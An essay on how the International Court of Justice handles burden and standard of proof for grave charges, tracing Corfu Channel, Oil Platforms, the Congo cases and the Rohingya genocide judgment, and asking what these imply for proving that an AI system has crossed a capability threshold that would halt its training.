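# Standards of proof for grave charges at the International Court of Justice, and what they imply for AI training halts

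## How the World Court decides disputed facts

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), or World Court, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. It sits in The Hague and settles legal disputes between states. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms. Under its founding text, the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, only states may be parties to a case, so a general, a minister or a company cannot be a defendant there.

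The Court decides whether a state broke an obligation it owed to others, but it does not convict anyone. If it finds a breach, it can order the state to stop, guarantee that it will not do so again, and repair the damage. Personal guilt is a matter for criminal courts such as the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which convicted several men of genocide for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. When the ICJ declined in 2007 to hold Serbia itself responsible for committing that genocide, press reports and the UN's news service described Serbia as cleared or acquitted. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, points out that the judges had found only that the evidence fell short of the level they required.

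The Court's standard of proof for grave charges became a current issue on 19 November 2026, when the Court held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom its security forces attacked in 2017. The Gambia had brought the case, and the vote was nine to six. Keitner (2026) notes in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide.

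The parties present the evidence, first in written pleadings and then at a public hearing. The Court may ask a state for documents, but if the state refuses, the Statute provides only for a formal note of the refusal. The Court may also commission an enquiry or an expert opinion. Live testimony plays a small part. In the Rohingya case, a dispute about killings across a region, the judges heard four witnesses and one expert in person, according to the *ICJ* page of the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). The judges decide by simple majority, so a fact can count as established even if several of them remain unpersuaded.

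### Burden, standard, weight and inference

Arguments about proof before the Court go wrong mostly because people confuse four things with one another. Suppose state A accuses state B of shelling a village near their border, and B denies it.

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is not good enough. It normally lies on the party making a claim, so that party loses if the judges are undecided. The other party may come under heavy pressure to answer even though the burden has not moved. Just Security, a law and policy site, makes this point about the reports of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar. Myanmar had no legal duty to disprove the reports, but it faced a tactical choice between attacking the mission's methods, bringing contrary evidence, and accepting a higher risk that the Court would believe the reports.

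The standard of proof is how sure the judges must be before they treat the shelling as a fact. Some legal systems also use "burden of proof" for this, which causes a lot of confusion. In January 2026, Myanmar's representative told the Court that The Gambia had "failed to meet its burden of proof", Reuters reported in *Myanmar tells World Court Gambia has not proven Rohingya genocide case*. The phrase covered both ideas: The Gambia had to prove its case, and it had not proved it well enough. Philippe Sands, counsel for The Gambia, referred more clearly to the standard alone when he told the judges that the remaining question was whether they were "fully convinced", according to Courthouse News.

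Weight is how much a piece of evidence counts. A dated satellite image of the craters will count for more than a newspaper story that quotes unnamed officials. The ICJ has very few technical rules that exclude evidence, so the judges admit nearly everything and weigh it afterwards. The ICJ's judgment of 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* devotes one paragraph to the burden of proof, one to the standard of proof, and forty-nine to the weight of the testimonies, reports and other materials.

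"Weight" also has a second sense, which Bills traces to the economist John Maynard Keynes. A claim can look 80 per cent likely on the word of two witnesses or on two hundred documents, but the documents are a better basis for a decision. Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always adds to the weight behind it. Later writers use the term "resilience" for how far the assessment would change if more information arrived. A standard of proof that mentions only probability doesn't account for this second kind of weight.

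Rules of inference govern how judges move from facts that a party has proved to a fact that it cannot prove directly. For example, A may have no witness who saw the guns fire, but may prove that the shells came from a ridge where B's army had a battery. A lenient rule would let the judges adopt the most likely explanation. For genocidal intent, the ICJ applies a strict rule, the only-reasonable-inference test, which lets judges infer the intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Under a similar rule, A's claim may fail if a militia also had guns on the ridge, even though B's army more likely fired the shells.

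A strict rule of inference and a high standard of proof both make a charge harder to prove, and they are easy to confuse. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), an article published some months before the judgment, lists them separately and argues that together they make findings of genocide rare by design. They do overlap, since a judge who sees a second reasonable explanation can hardly be fully convinced of the first. But the standard applies to every disputed fact, including whether any shells landed, while the inference rule matters only where direct proof is missing.

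### The ladder of standards, and the judge's inner conviction

Lawyers in the common-law countries, meaning England and the places whose law descends from it, usually picture standards of proof as a ladder.

The lowest of the three familiar standards of proof is the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence. It is the ordinary standard in civil cases. Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof*, quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who explains that a claimant meets this standard if the tribunal can say "we think it more probable than not", but not if the probabilities are equal. The next standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, is mainly American and requires the fact to be highly probable. US courts use it in civil cases with unusually serious consequences, such as a loss of civil liberties. The highest is proof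 beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, which requires near-certainty but does not require ruling out every imaginable doubt. Commentators who put a number on it tend to say 90 to 95 per cent.

The standards of proof are less fixed than the picture of a ladder suggests. In a 1950 case Denning denied that either civil or criminal law had an absolute standard, and said that the degree of proof depended on the subject matter. In a 2008 case about professional discipline, New Zealand's Supreme Court held instead that the civil standard stays the same when an allegation is serious, but that decision-makers will naturally want stronger evidence before they find such an allegation more probable than not. So a legal system can respond to the gravity of a claim by raising the standard, or it can keep the same standard and expect that a grave claim will need stronger evidence to meet it. The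 difference matters when the evidence for a grave claim is decent but not overwhelming.

In the civil-law tradition of much of continental Europe, proof depends instead on the judge's state of mind, the *intime conviction* or inner conviction. Under the French Code of Criminal Procedure, those who judge must answer a single question, whether they have an inner conviction. French civil courts apply the same standard, although no code provision states it.

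Scholars disagree about how subjective inner conviction is. The Italian proceduralist Michele Taruffo, whom Bills quotes, calls it "sort of a black box" and complains that judges need not explain how they reached it. Farnelli argues that it is no more subjective than the common-law standards, because judges must reason from experience and logic and show that reasoning in the decision. The civil-law and common-law traditions also borrow from each other. Italy's Code of Criminal Procedure now requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Spain's Supreme Court has adopted the same phrase. Bills cites empirical work by Mark Schweizer suggesting that the two traditions do not reach very different results, despite their different vocabulary.

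Both traditions are present on the ICJ's bench, since the Statute requires the bodies that elect the judges to see that the world's principal legal systems are represented. This may help explain the wording the Court has used for genocide since 2007, when it asked for "fully conclusive" evidence and said it must be "fully convinced". To a French lawyer, that wording describes a judge's state of mind, while an English lawyer is more likely to read it as the highest in a series of standards of proof.

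### A Statute without a standard

The Court's governing texts do not settle which reading is right. Farnelli found no standard of proof in the Statute, the Rules of Court or the Practice Directions. The nearest thing is Article 53 of the Statute, which applies when a state fails to appear or to defend its case. The other state may then ask for judgment in its favour, but the Court must first satisfy itself that the claim is "well founded in fact and law". This rules out an automatic win by default, but it does not specify how sure the judges must be, and it does not apply to the usual case, in which both states take part.

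The Statute lets the Court apply general principles of law that nations share, so if national courts all used one standard of proof, the ICJ could adopt it. Farnelli thinks their standards differ too much for this, both between common-law and civil-law systems and within each. That seems right about doctrine, but if Schweizer is correct about results, national systems differ less in practice than their textbooks imply. Farnelli argues that the ICJ has the power to choose a standard itself, because a court that is free to weigh evidence must also be free to decide how much is enough.

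The Court has used that freedom without announcing a default standard of proof, and Bills found none after reviewing its contentious cases. Instead, there is a rough pattern of gravity scaling, in which the required proof rises with the seriousness of the charge. In disputes over land and sea boundaries, the Court asks for "sufficient" evidence, which Bills thinks may amount to little more than a balance of probabilities. In ordinary claims that a state broke an obligation, "sufficient" seems to require more, closer to "convincing". For unlawful uses of force, the judges have looked for "conclusive" evidence, and for genocide, "fully conclusive" evidence.

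Bills treats those last two as separate standards. Farnelli allows that such phrases may only be different wordings of a few familiar standards, the highest being proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court's texts do not show which view is correct. This uncertainty is awkward for a state preparing a case, because it may not learn what level of proof it needed until it reads the judgment.

### Genocide and specific intent

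The Court has required the strongest proof for charges of genocide, partly because of how the law defines the crime. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires both an act and an intent. The acts are killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Whoever commits the act must intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such. Lawyers call this specific intent, or *dolus specialis*, and it distinguishes genocide from other atrocities.

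An army unit might enter a village and shoot two hundred people, all from one religious minority. If the commander wants to punish the village for sheltering insurgents and frighten its neighbours into leaving, the killings are mass murder, and very probably a war crime or a crime against humanity. The same killings would be genocide only if the commander wants the minority to stop existing in that region.

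Photographs and graves can prove killings, but they cannot show directly what a commander wanted. Governments seldom write down an intent to destroy a group, so a court usually has to infer it from the pattern of what the forces did. The judges in the Rohingya case disagreed about that inference. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the majority was convinced of an intent to destroy. The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the attacks.

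The commander in the second version might have mixed motives and want the village's land as well. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, stresses that all the judges agreed that genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An alternative explanation defeats the charge if it accounts for the conduct in place of an intent to destroy, but not if it merely exists alongside that intent.

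### A finding that would halt AI training

Suppose that states agreed to halt the training of artificial intelligence systems, the long and expensive computation through which developers build a model's abilities, once a system reached a capability threshold. The threshold would be a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Somebody would have to decide that a system had reached it. This decision, the trigger finding, would often rest on contested evidence: test results that inspectors and the developer read differently, or partial successes that might or might not indicate the full ability. All four matters from the border village would arise again, beginning with who has to prove what and how sure the decision-maker must be. Following the ICJ's pattern, one might expect a demanding standard, since a halt could cause heavy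 losses for a developer or a whole country, and a wrong one would be hard to make good. But a trigger finding could simply declare a hazard, as an engineer does in closing a bridge, without accusing anyone, and a body that waits until it is fully convinced may act only after the harm has happened. Should the gravity of such a finding raise the standard of proof, or should its protective purpose lower it?

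## Corfu Channel (1949): where the language of "exceptional gravity" began

The Court's practice of asking for stronger proof of graver charges began with the first dispute it decided on the merits. On 22 October 1946, four British warships left the Greek port of Corfu and steamed north through the strait between the island and Albania. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944, checked it again early in 1945, and regarded the route as safe. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters outside the Bay of Saranda. Another destroyer, *Volage*, took *Saumarez* in tow and struck a second mine. The explosions killed 44 men, injured 42, and damaged *Saumarez* so badly that the navy had to abandon it.

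In May an Albanian shore battery had fired at two British cruisers in the same channel, and Britain sent the October squadron partly to see whether Albania would fire again. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers entered Albanian waters against Albania's express wishes and cut twenty-two moored mines of the German GY type.

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice first had to decide whether mines from this field had caused the explosions. Albania suggested that someone had laid the field after 22 October, in which case other mines must have hit the ships. Court-appointed experts, naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, concluded that only moored contact mines with a charge of about 600 pounds could have caused the damage. The Court dismissed Albania's suggestion as "too improbable to be accepted". It then turned to Albania's part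 in the minelaying, on which Britain argued several alternative theories.

### The charge of collusion

The most direct theory, that Albania had laid the mines itself, hardly featured in the hearings. Britain never withdrew it but produced no evidence for it, and Albania pointed out that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. The judges did not consider the matter further. Ecer (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Dr. Ecer*, thought Albania deserved an explicit rejection of so serious an accusation. Ecer was a Czechoslovak law professor whom Albania had chosen as a judge for the case, as a party may do when the bench has no judge of its nationality.

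Britain focused on the theory that two Yugoslav warships, the *Mljet* and the *Meljine*, had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness was Karel Kovacic, a former lieutenant-commander in the Yugoslav navy. He testified that he saw mines loaded onto two ships at the Yugoslav port of Sibenik, and that the ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. Kovacic had only heard from others what the ships did in between. Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, recounted that an officer whom Kovacic refused to name had spoken of the minelaying after hearing about it from another. Krylov called this "hearsay in the second degree".

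The Court sent two of its experts to Sibenik to check the story. According to Krylov, they found that many of the things Kovacic described were physically impossible. The majority held, without deciding whether Kovacic was honest, that loading mines at Sibenik did not prove laying them off Saranda, and that the second-hand statements fell "short of conclusive evidence". They added that an accusation "of such exceptional gravity" called for more certainty than Britain's evidence could provide. They cited no authority for this and did not say how much certainty would have been enough.

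Britain also relied on circumstantial evidence, arguing that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with GY mines and had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance with Albania in July 1946. The judges answered that nobody had proved that Yugoslavia possessed such mines, and that a treaty, however close the alliance, did not show that its signatories had joined in a crime. It remained unknown who had laid the mines. The dissenters agreed with the majority on this part of the case, and *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Winiarski* (1949) accepted the majority's reasons for finding no decisive proof of collusion.

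### Control of the coast

Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. But it also held that control of the territory does not show that the state knew, or even ought to have known, of the act. By itself, such control "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof".

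The judges gave no reasons for this limit. Under the opposite rule, a state with a long, thinly watched coast would be liable for any unlawful act that smugglers or a foreign navy committed there, unless it could prove that it did not know about the act.

Albania's control of its territory did affect how Britain could prove its case. The lookouts, their orders and their reports were all on the Albanian side, and a state in Britain's position often cannot obtain direct proof. The Court held that such a state should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Britain defended its November minesweeping partly as a way to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them, but the judges unanimously held that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. They warned that a right to intervene for evidence would belong in practice to the most powerful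 states. They did not link this ruling to the one on inference, but the two are compatible, because a state that may not seize evidence needs another way to prove its case.

The Court allowed such inferences only if they "leave no room for reasonable doubt". *Corfu Channel Case*, a 1949 editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, nevertheless concluded that the looser rule on evidence "had the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". The comment is right that the rule put pressure on Albania, but Albania had nothing to answer until Britain had built a case strong enough to support its inferences.

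### The evidence that Albania knew

Part of that case concerned Albania's behaviour. Its government had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946 and had demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass. After the British sweep, it sent telegrams to the United Nations protesting about the minesweepers but did not complain about whoever had mined its waters. Greece appointed a commission to inquire into the explosions, but Albania opened no investigation. The majority thought a government might well behave like this if it knew of the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

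The other evidence concerned what lookouts on the coast could see. The experts estimated that the minelayers would have spent two to two and a half hours in the area, passing within about 500 metres of the shore. On the moonless evening of 28 January 1949, they ran a test with a small, unlit ship at St George's Monastery, where Albania had a lookout post. The observers could hear the ship's motor at 1,800 metres and see the ship out to about 1,900. The experts reported that coastguards at three named posts must have noticed the minelaying if they kept a normal watch with binoculars in normal weather.

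The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. Even if the minelayers had come on the last possible night, Albania would still have had time to warn the British squadron, because a lookout reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", on freedom of navigation, and on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. By eleven votes to five, it held Albania responsible for the explosions. It later set compensation at £843,947.

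Britain had offered seven circumstantial points to prove collusion, including Albania's conduct and the risk that lookouts would spot the minelayers. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Badawi Pasha (1949) objected that the majority found these points too weak for that purpose but then relied on some of them to prove knowledge. He thought the evidence justified strong suspicion of both collusion and knowledge but proved neither.

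The objection fails logically because a government can know about minelaying without colluding in it, so facts that fall short of proving collusion may still prove knowledge. A court might be sure that a landlord had seen a tenant's stolen goods in the hall, yet be unable to show that the landlord had helped to store them. Badawi Pasha's argument about the facts was stronger. Without collusion, Albania would have known of the minelaying only if somebody on the coast had seen it, and the evidence for that was incomplete.

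The experts' conclusion assumed a lookout post at Denta Point, the best placed of the three, but the Court accepted that nobody had proved there was one. The Court relied instead on the experts' view that lookouts at the other two posts would have seen the ships. But nobody knew the date of the minelaying, so nobody knew the weather, which is often bad on that coast in October. Krylov added that the test took place on a calm, clear night, with observers who knew when the ship had set out, and that the nearest mine lay 2,000 metres from the monastery. Even Britain's counsel conceded in the closing speech that the local authorities might not have noticed anything.

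Albania's behaviour could also be read in other ways. Judge Zoričić, in a declaration attached to the judgment, thought it unsafe to infer much from the conduct of a new government with no diplomatic experience. Ecer maintained that Albania first learned of the minefield from a British note of 9 December, so its silence about mines in November proved nothing. The majority believed Albania already knew by November. Ecer also argued that a guilty government would have used the three weeks before the sweep to remove the mines. This argument is less persuasive. Azevedo (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo*, replied to the same point that clearing the field with the British watching would have been much harder than laying it.

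The majority evidently found the combination convincing, but an inference that depends on the weather and the alertness of lookouts, on a night nobody could identify, seems to leave some room for reasonable doubt. The vote may also overstate support for the inference. Krylov mentioned that some judges based Albania's responsibility on a lack of vigilance instead of knowledge. Azevedo did so, finding the proof of knowledge inadequate but holding Albania responsible for negligence because it had not posted lookouts in the best places. He thought a finding that Albania knew was too grave to make on such evidence, and unnecessary when Britain only wanted compensation. Badawi Pasha answered that international law imposed no general duty of vigilance on coastal states, and that Britain's own counsel had accepted that Albania was not responsible unless it knew.

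### A strict standard with loose means of proof

Bills finds a "dual logic" in the case, a cautious standard of proof for grave allegations combined with flexibility about how a party may meet it. In principle the two are compatible, because the gravity of a charge affects how sure the judges must be, while control of the evidence affects what materials they may rely on. The Court did not lower the standard for Britain when it allowed circumstantial evidence, since it still required that the evidence leave "no room for reasonable doubt", which is about as demanding as the criminal standard.

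A strict standard of proof is hard to reconcile with the use of inference when judges apply both to the same facts. Badawi Pasha observed that circumstantial proof aims at certainty but usually attains only a high degree of probability. Allowing inference therefore does little for the victim if judges still insist on near-certainty, and if they accept a high probability, the standard is strict mostly in name. To avoid weakening the standard, Krylov insisted on "clear and indisputable" facts and doubted that a court could ever hold a state responsible on indirect evidence. That would protect any state able to keep witnesses away. Azevedo's position seems better: national courts convict people of the most serious crimes on indirect evidence, so an international court should not refuse it.

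The Court did not always hold a state's control of evidence against it. Albania had complained that the October passage violated its sovereignty, and the Court asked Britain for the naval orders behind it. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' movements supported, and they rejected Albania's complaint. Ecer found the refusal suspicious, but thought it too little to rebut the presumption that states act lawfully. An AI agreement could specify in advance whether such a refusal counts against the party that makes it.

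### How much one sentence can bear

The sentence about exceptional gravity has long been cited, although it only closed a discussion of one witness. It is unclear which state the judges had in mind. The International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment ties the remark to the alleged collusion, which was a charge against Albania as well as Yugoslavia. But Kovacic's story was about Yugoslav ships, and Yugoslavia was not a party. It had let Albania submit some Yugoslav documents, but it could not question the witness or argue its case. Azevedo thought that the Court, whose jurisdiction depends on consent, should not say, even in passing, that an absent state had acted unlawfully. Some of the majority's caution may therefore have come from Yugoslavia's absence rather than the gravity of the charge.

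The sentence may not have affected the result either. If Krylov was right about Kovacic's errors, the charge would have failed under any standard. A higher standard would have made a difference only for a judge who believed Kovacic and thought collusion more likely than not. We can't tell whether it did, because the majority left open whether Kovacic was truthful.

Another problem with treating the case as the source of gravity scaling is that the judges never applied a clearly lower standard to a lesser charge. They also required the proof of Albania's knowledge to exclude reasonable doubt. Letting ships sail into a known minefield is itself a grave wrong, so this requirement is consistent with scaling but does not illustrate it. The closest neutral comparison is the finding on what caused the explosions, where the judges spoke only of improbability, but the expert evidence on that point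 was strong enough to satisfy a criminal court.

The majority also gave no reason why gravity should matter. Ecer did in his dissent, citing an English treatise on evidence that called for greater assurance before attaching a "stigma of crime" to a person. He added that this applied even more to states, because a mistaken judgment could harm thousands of people. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (Bills, 2023) found that, more than seventy years later, the Court had still not explained its rationale or defined "exceptional gravity". The 1949 sentence is a sensible comment on weak evidence but a weak basis for a general rule. The Court relied on it in 2007 when it required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide from Bosnia.

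## Oil Platforms (2003) and the complaint that the Court does not state its standards

Fifty-four years after *Corfu Channel*, the Court again had to decide who had laid a mine. Iran and Iraq, at war for most of the 1980s, both laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral merchant ships suffered heavily. The US Navy, which escorted tankers there, attacked Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and April 1988, each time a few days after a missile or mine had hit an American ship. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty that guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries. The United States admitted the attacks but relied on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests".

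In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) interpreted this exception by reference to the law of self-defence. To justify its use of force, the United States therefore had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it and that attacking the platforms was a necessary and proportionate response. This meant that the United States had to prove a grave charge against Iran even though it was the defendant.

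### The missile and the mine

On 16 October 1987 a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six of the crew. The United States argued that Iran had fired a Chinese-made Silkworm missile from Iraq's Fao peninsula, which Iranian forces had occupied. Iran replied that the launch sites at Fao did not work. It suggested that Iraq had fired the missile, since Iraq had an interest in drawing other countries into the conflict.

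The United States had no fragments of the missile. It offered satellite and aerial images of the alleged launch sites, an expert's statement about fragments from earlier strikes, and the testimony of a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead from the direction of Fao. The Court found the images too unclear to show that Iran had missile-firing equipment there. The officer had made his statement ten years after the event and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. He had signed the statement in English and Arabic, but only the English version gave the missile's bearing. Several shipping-industry publications had blamed Iran, but the Court did not know their sources. It concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient".

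A mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts* in international waters on 14 April 1988 and injured ten sailors. Over the next few days, American, Belgian and Dutch crews found moored mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers, which matched those on other Iranian mines, including some aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian vessel US forces had boarded the year before. The International Court of Justice noted that Iraq had been laying mines too, and called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

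The missile evidence had so many gaps that it might have failed even on a balance of probabilities. The mine evidence would probably have met that standard, because Iraq could be responsible only if it had laid a mine among Iranian ones or obtained Iranian mines. In *Corfu Channel* the judges had inferred from mines swept nearby what had hit the British ships. So in 2003 the Court seems to have required much more than a balance of probabilities, but it did not say how much more, or why.

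The Court made its standard harder to work out by writing that it did not have to decide "on the basis of a balance of evidence" whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile. That could mean that a balance of probabilities was not enough. It could also mean only that the judges did not have to pick the more likely of two suspects, because the United States would lose unless it proved its case against Iran.

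The choice of standard probably did not change the result. The judges held that the incidents before October 1987 did not amount to an armed attack on the United States, even if Iran was responsible for all of them. They were also not satisfied that attacking the platforms was necessary on either occasion, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. Iran's claim also failed, because the Court found no breach of the treaty's guarantee of free commerce. The vote on that point was 14 to 2, UN News reported in *International Court of Justice* (2003).

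### Three judges ask what would have been enough

Three members of the majority criticised how the Court had handled the evidence. Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected that the Court had placed the burden of proof on the United States without explaining by what standard it found the evidence insufficient. Earlier judgments gave the parties little guidance beyond a general agreement that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia had discussed their own standards in some detail. Higgins thought the ICJ should likewise "make clear what standards of proof it requires" for different sorts of facts. If the judges did not want to announce a general standard, they could at least have stated the one they used in this case.

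Higgins also found the treatment of the evidence uneven. The Court spent fifteen paragraphs on the missile, where the evidence conflicted, and one on the mine, where she thought it all pointed the same way. She objected that nobody could tell how the majority had reached its conclusion about the mine, though she did not say the conclusion was wrong. This seems the more serious of her complaints, because even if the Court had written that it required "clear and convincing" evidence, the United States would still not have known why matching serial numbers fell short.

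*Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* asked whether "sufficient" evidence had to be preponderant, convincing, overwhelming or beyond a reasonable doubt. Buergenthal pointed out that the Court had required "sufficient" evidence about the missile and then "conclusive" evidence about the mine, without explaining the change. He also objected that the Court had examined the American evidence piece by piece. A threat by Iran's president three months before the missile strike could not prove who fired the missile, but it was relevant to Iran's intentions and might have counted for more alongside the other evidence.

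Buergenthal's main disagreement was about what the United States had to prove. He read the treaty's exception as covering measures that a government had convincing reasons to believe were necessary, given the facts before it. On that reading, the United States did not have to prove that Iran fired the missile, only that it was reasonable to think so. The majority rejected any such latitude and called the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective". There is good reason to be strict about the use of force, because a state can reasonably suspect the wrong country and attack it. But Buergenthal was right that what must be proved matters as much as the standard of proof. It is easier to prove that a belief in a danger was reasonable than to prove who caused the danger, even if the judges must be equally sure in both cases. An AI agreement could require inspectors to prove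 that a system has a dangerous ability, or only that they have good reason to think it does.

In his separate opinion, Judge Owada (2003) accepted that the United States had not proved its case but thought the contest was unequal. Iran did not have to prove the attacks on its platforms, because they were public knowledge. The United States had to prove secret acts by Iran in a sea where Iraq, which was not a party to the case, was probably doing the same things. If the United States failed, it risked being responsible for an unlawful use of force.

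Owada's point is a problem for the idea that graver charges require stronger proof. A demanding standard protected Iran from a grave accusation, but it also made the Court more likely to find the American attacks unjustified, which is a grave finding too. The seriousness of the charge against Iran therefore can't determine how much proof to require when the alternative is a serious finding against the United States.

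Owada wanted the Court to do more to establish the facts, on its own initiative if necessary. He also quoted an earlier judge, Hersch Lauterpacht, who had warned in 1957 against making proof "unduly exacting". With more active fact-finding, the Court would not have had to rely entirely on what the two governments chose to submit, but it might not have found much so long after the war and without Iraq's participation.

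### Proof in other cases

The Court had been no clearer in 1986, when it decided Nicaragua's case against the United States over military action and support for armed rebels. Higgins wrote that it "did not even attempt to articulate the standard of proof" and merely called the evidence on various points "insufficient". The Court was much more explicit about how much weight to give evidence. It warned, for example, that many reports of an event may all come from one source, in which case they deserve no more weight than that source. The judges in *Oil Platforms* applied this warning to the shipping publications.

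The United States had refused to take part in the main phase of the Nicaragua case, so the Court also had to explain how it would treat the claims of the only state present. Farnelli recounts that the Court aimed at "the same degree of certainty as in any other case". This was fair to the United States but not very informative, because the Court had not said what degree of certainty it required in other cases.

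In 2005 the Court decided a claim by the Democratic Republic of the Congo that Uganda had invaded it, killed civilians and looted its resources. Farnelli found that the judges asked whether the evidence was "convincing", "credible" or "conclusive", and used the first two words interchangeably when discussing looting. Judge Kateka argued in dissent that the Court should have applied the standard for charges of exceptional gravity. The majority never used that phrase, although it held Uganda responsible for an unlawful use of force and for the killing and torture of civilians. These charges were at least as grave as the one in *Corfu Channel*, so either the Court had stopped treating unlawful force as exceptionally grave or it was applying a high standard without saying so.

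The Court was more open about its standard of proof in *Armed Activities* (2022), when it returned to the dispute to decide how much Uganda owed. It stated that the standard "may depend on the gravity of the acts alleged" and held that a state needs stronger proof to establish responsibility than to obtain compensation afterwards. One reason for the lower standard for compensation was that much of the evidence had disappeared or become inaccessible since the war, whereas in *Corfu Channel* the difficulty of obtaining evidence had affected only the kinds of proof that Britain could use.

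The judges accepted "reasonable estimates" of the damage and did not require the name of every victim. For Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied, they reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to show that a particular injury there did not result from its failures as an occupying power.

The Court still rejected Congo's estimate that it was owed compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths. Congo had taken a survey's figure of 3.9 million excess deaths in the war, rounded it up to 4 million, divided by ten for caution, and multiplied by 0.45 to represent Uganda's share of responsibility. The judges rejected the result because they could not tell from the surveys which deaths had a sufficiently direct connection with Uganda's unlawful acts. Congo had asked for more than $4.3 billion for harm to people alone, and the Court awarded $325 million for all harm combined, according to the Lieber Institute's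 *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*.

The 2022 judgment also drew on the practice of bodies that handle large numbers of war claims, which have accepted weaker proof and reduced the compensation to reflect the uncertainty. This approach suits money because an award can be any fraction of the claim. A finding that a state committed genocide cannot be scaled down in this way, but a halt to AI training could be shorter, or cover fewer systems, if the evidence is weaker. Although the Court was more open about its standards in this judgment, *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*, a case note, argues that the Court's use of standards of proof still raises concerns about consistency and clarity.

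Two years later the Court decided Ukraine's claims that Russia had failed to act against the financing of terrorism in eastern Ukraine and had discriminated against ethnic groups in Crimea. The International Court of Justice (2024) stressed that it was ruling only under the two treaties on those subjects, not on the wider war. It rejected most of Ukraine's claims, but found that Russia had breached the discrimination treaty in how it treated schooling in Ukrainian, and the terrorism-financing treaty by failing to investigate information Ukraine had sent about suspects.

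*Separate opinion, partly concurring and partly dissenting of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* (2024) objects that the majority set the threshold for the duty to investigate too low. Tuzmukhamedov, whom Russia had chosen for the case, thought that Russia could not have breached the duty because there had been no terrorism financing. This objection is weak because the treaty requires a state to investigate when it receives information about someone who is "alleged to have committed" an offence. If the duty began only once somebody had proved the offence, there would be little left to investigate. The Court could therefore find this breach without first establishing that anyone had financed terrorism. What a state has to prove depends partly on how the treaty describes the duty, however grave the subject is.

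### Do the phrases form a system?

Farnelli, who teaches at the University of Bologna, thinks the Court is more consistent than its vocabulary suggests. On this account, the Court first checks whether the other side has produced evidence against an alleged fact. If not, it usually treats the fact as established. This amounts to a prima facie standard, under which unanswered evidence is enough. In a 2007 ruling, for example, the Court accepted that a businessman named Diallo was a citizen of Guinea because Congo had not challenged Guinea's evidence. If there is contrary evidence, the judges weigh both sides' evidence, and for charges of exceptional gravity they require something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

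Farnelli argues that words like "sufficient" do not name a standard of proof, but are used only to say whether a party has met it. This explains some of the confusion about wording. He cites seventeen judgments between 1952 and 2018 that use "sufficient", on subjects as different as the ownership of small islands and genocide. It would be odd if the word required the same degree of proof in all of them.

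The weakness is in the second step, where the parties contest the facts and the standard matters most. Farnelli admits that *Oil Platforms* and the 2005 judgment on Congo raise doubts about which charges count as exceptionally grave, because the Court did not apply the *Corfu Channel* wording to accusations of unlawful force. He believes the Court used a lower standard in *Oil Platforms*, while Bills presents the case as an example of the demanding "conclusive" standard.

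In her thesis, Bills studied the Court's practice more broadly. She analysed the legal sources, quantitatively reviewed the standards the Court has stated and applied (tabulated in an appendix), and read selected cases closely. She found that the judges choose their standards inconsistently but not at random. Her "open-close" model describes them as open to many legal and practical considerations, but constrained by the Court's institutional position and the interests of the states before it. They are cautious when a finding would threaten a state's sovereignty or reputation, and more pragmatic when less is at stake.

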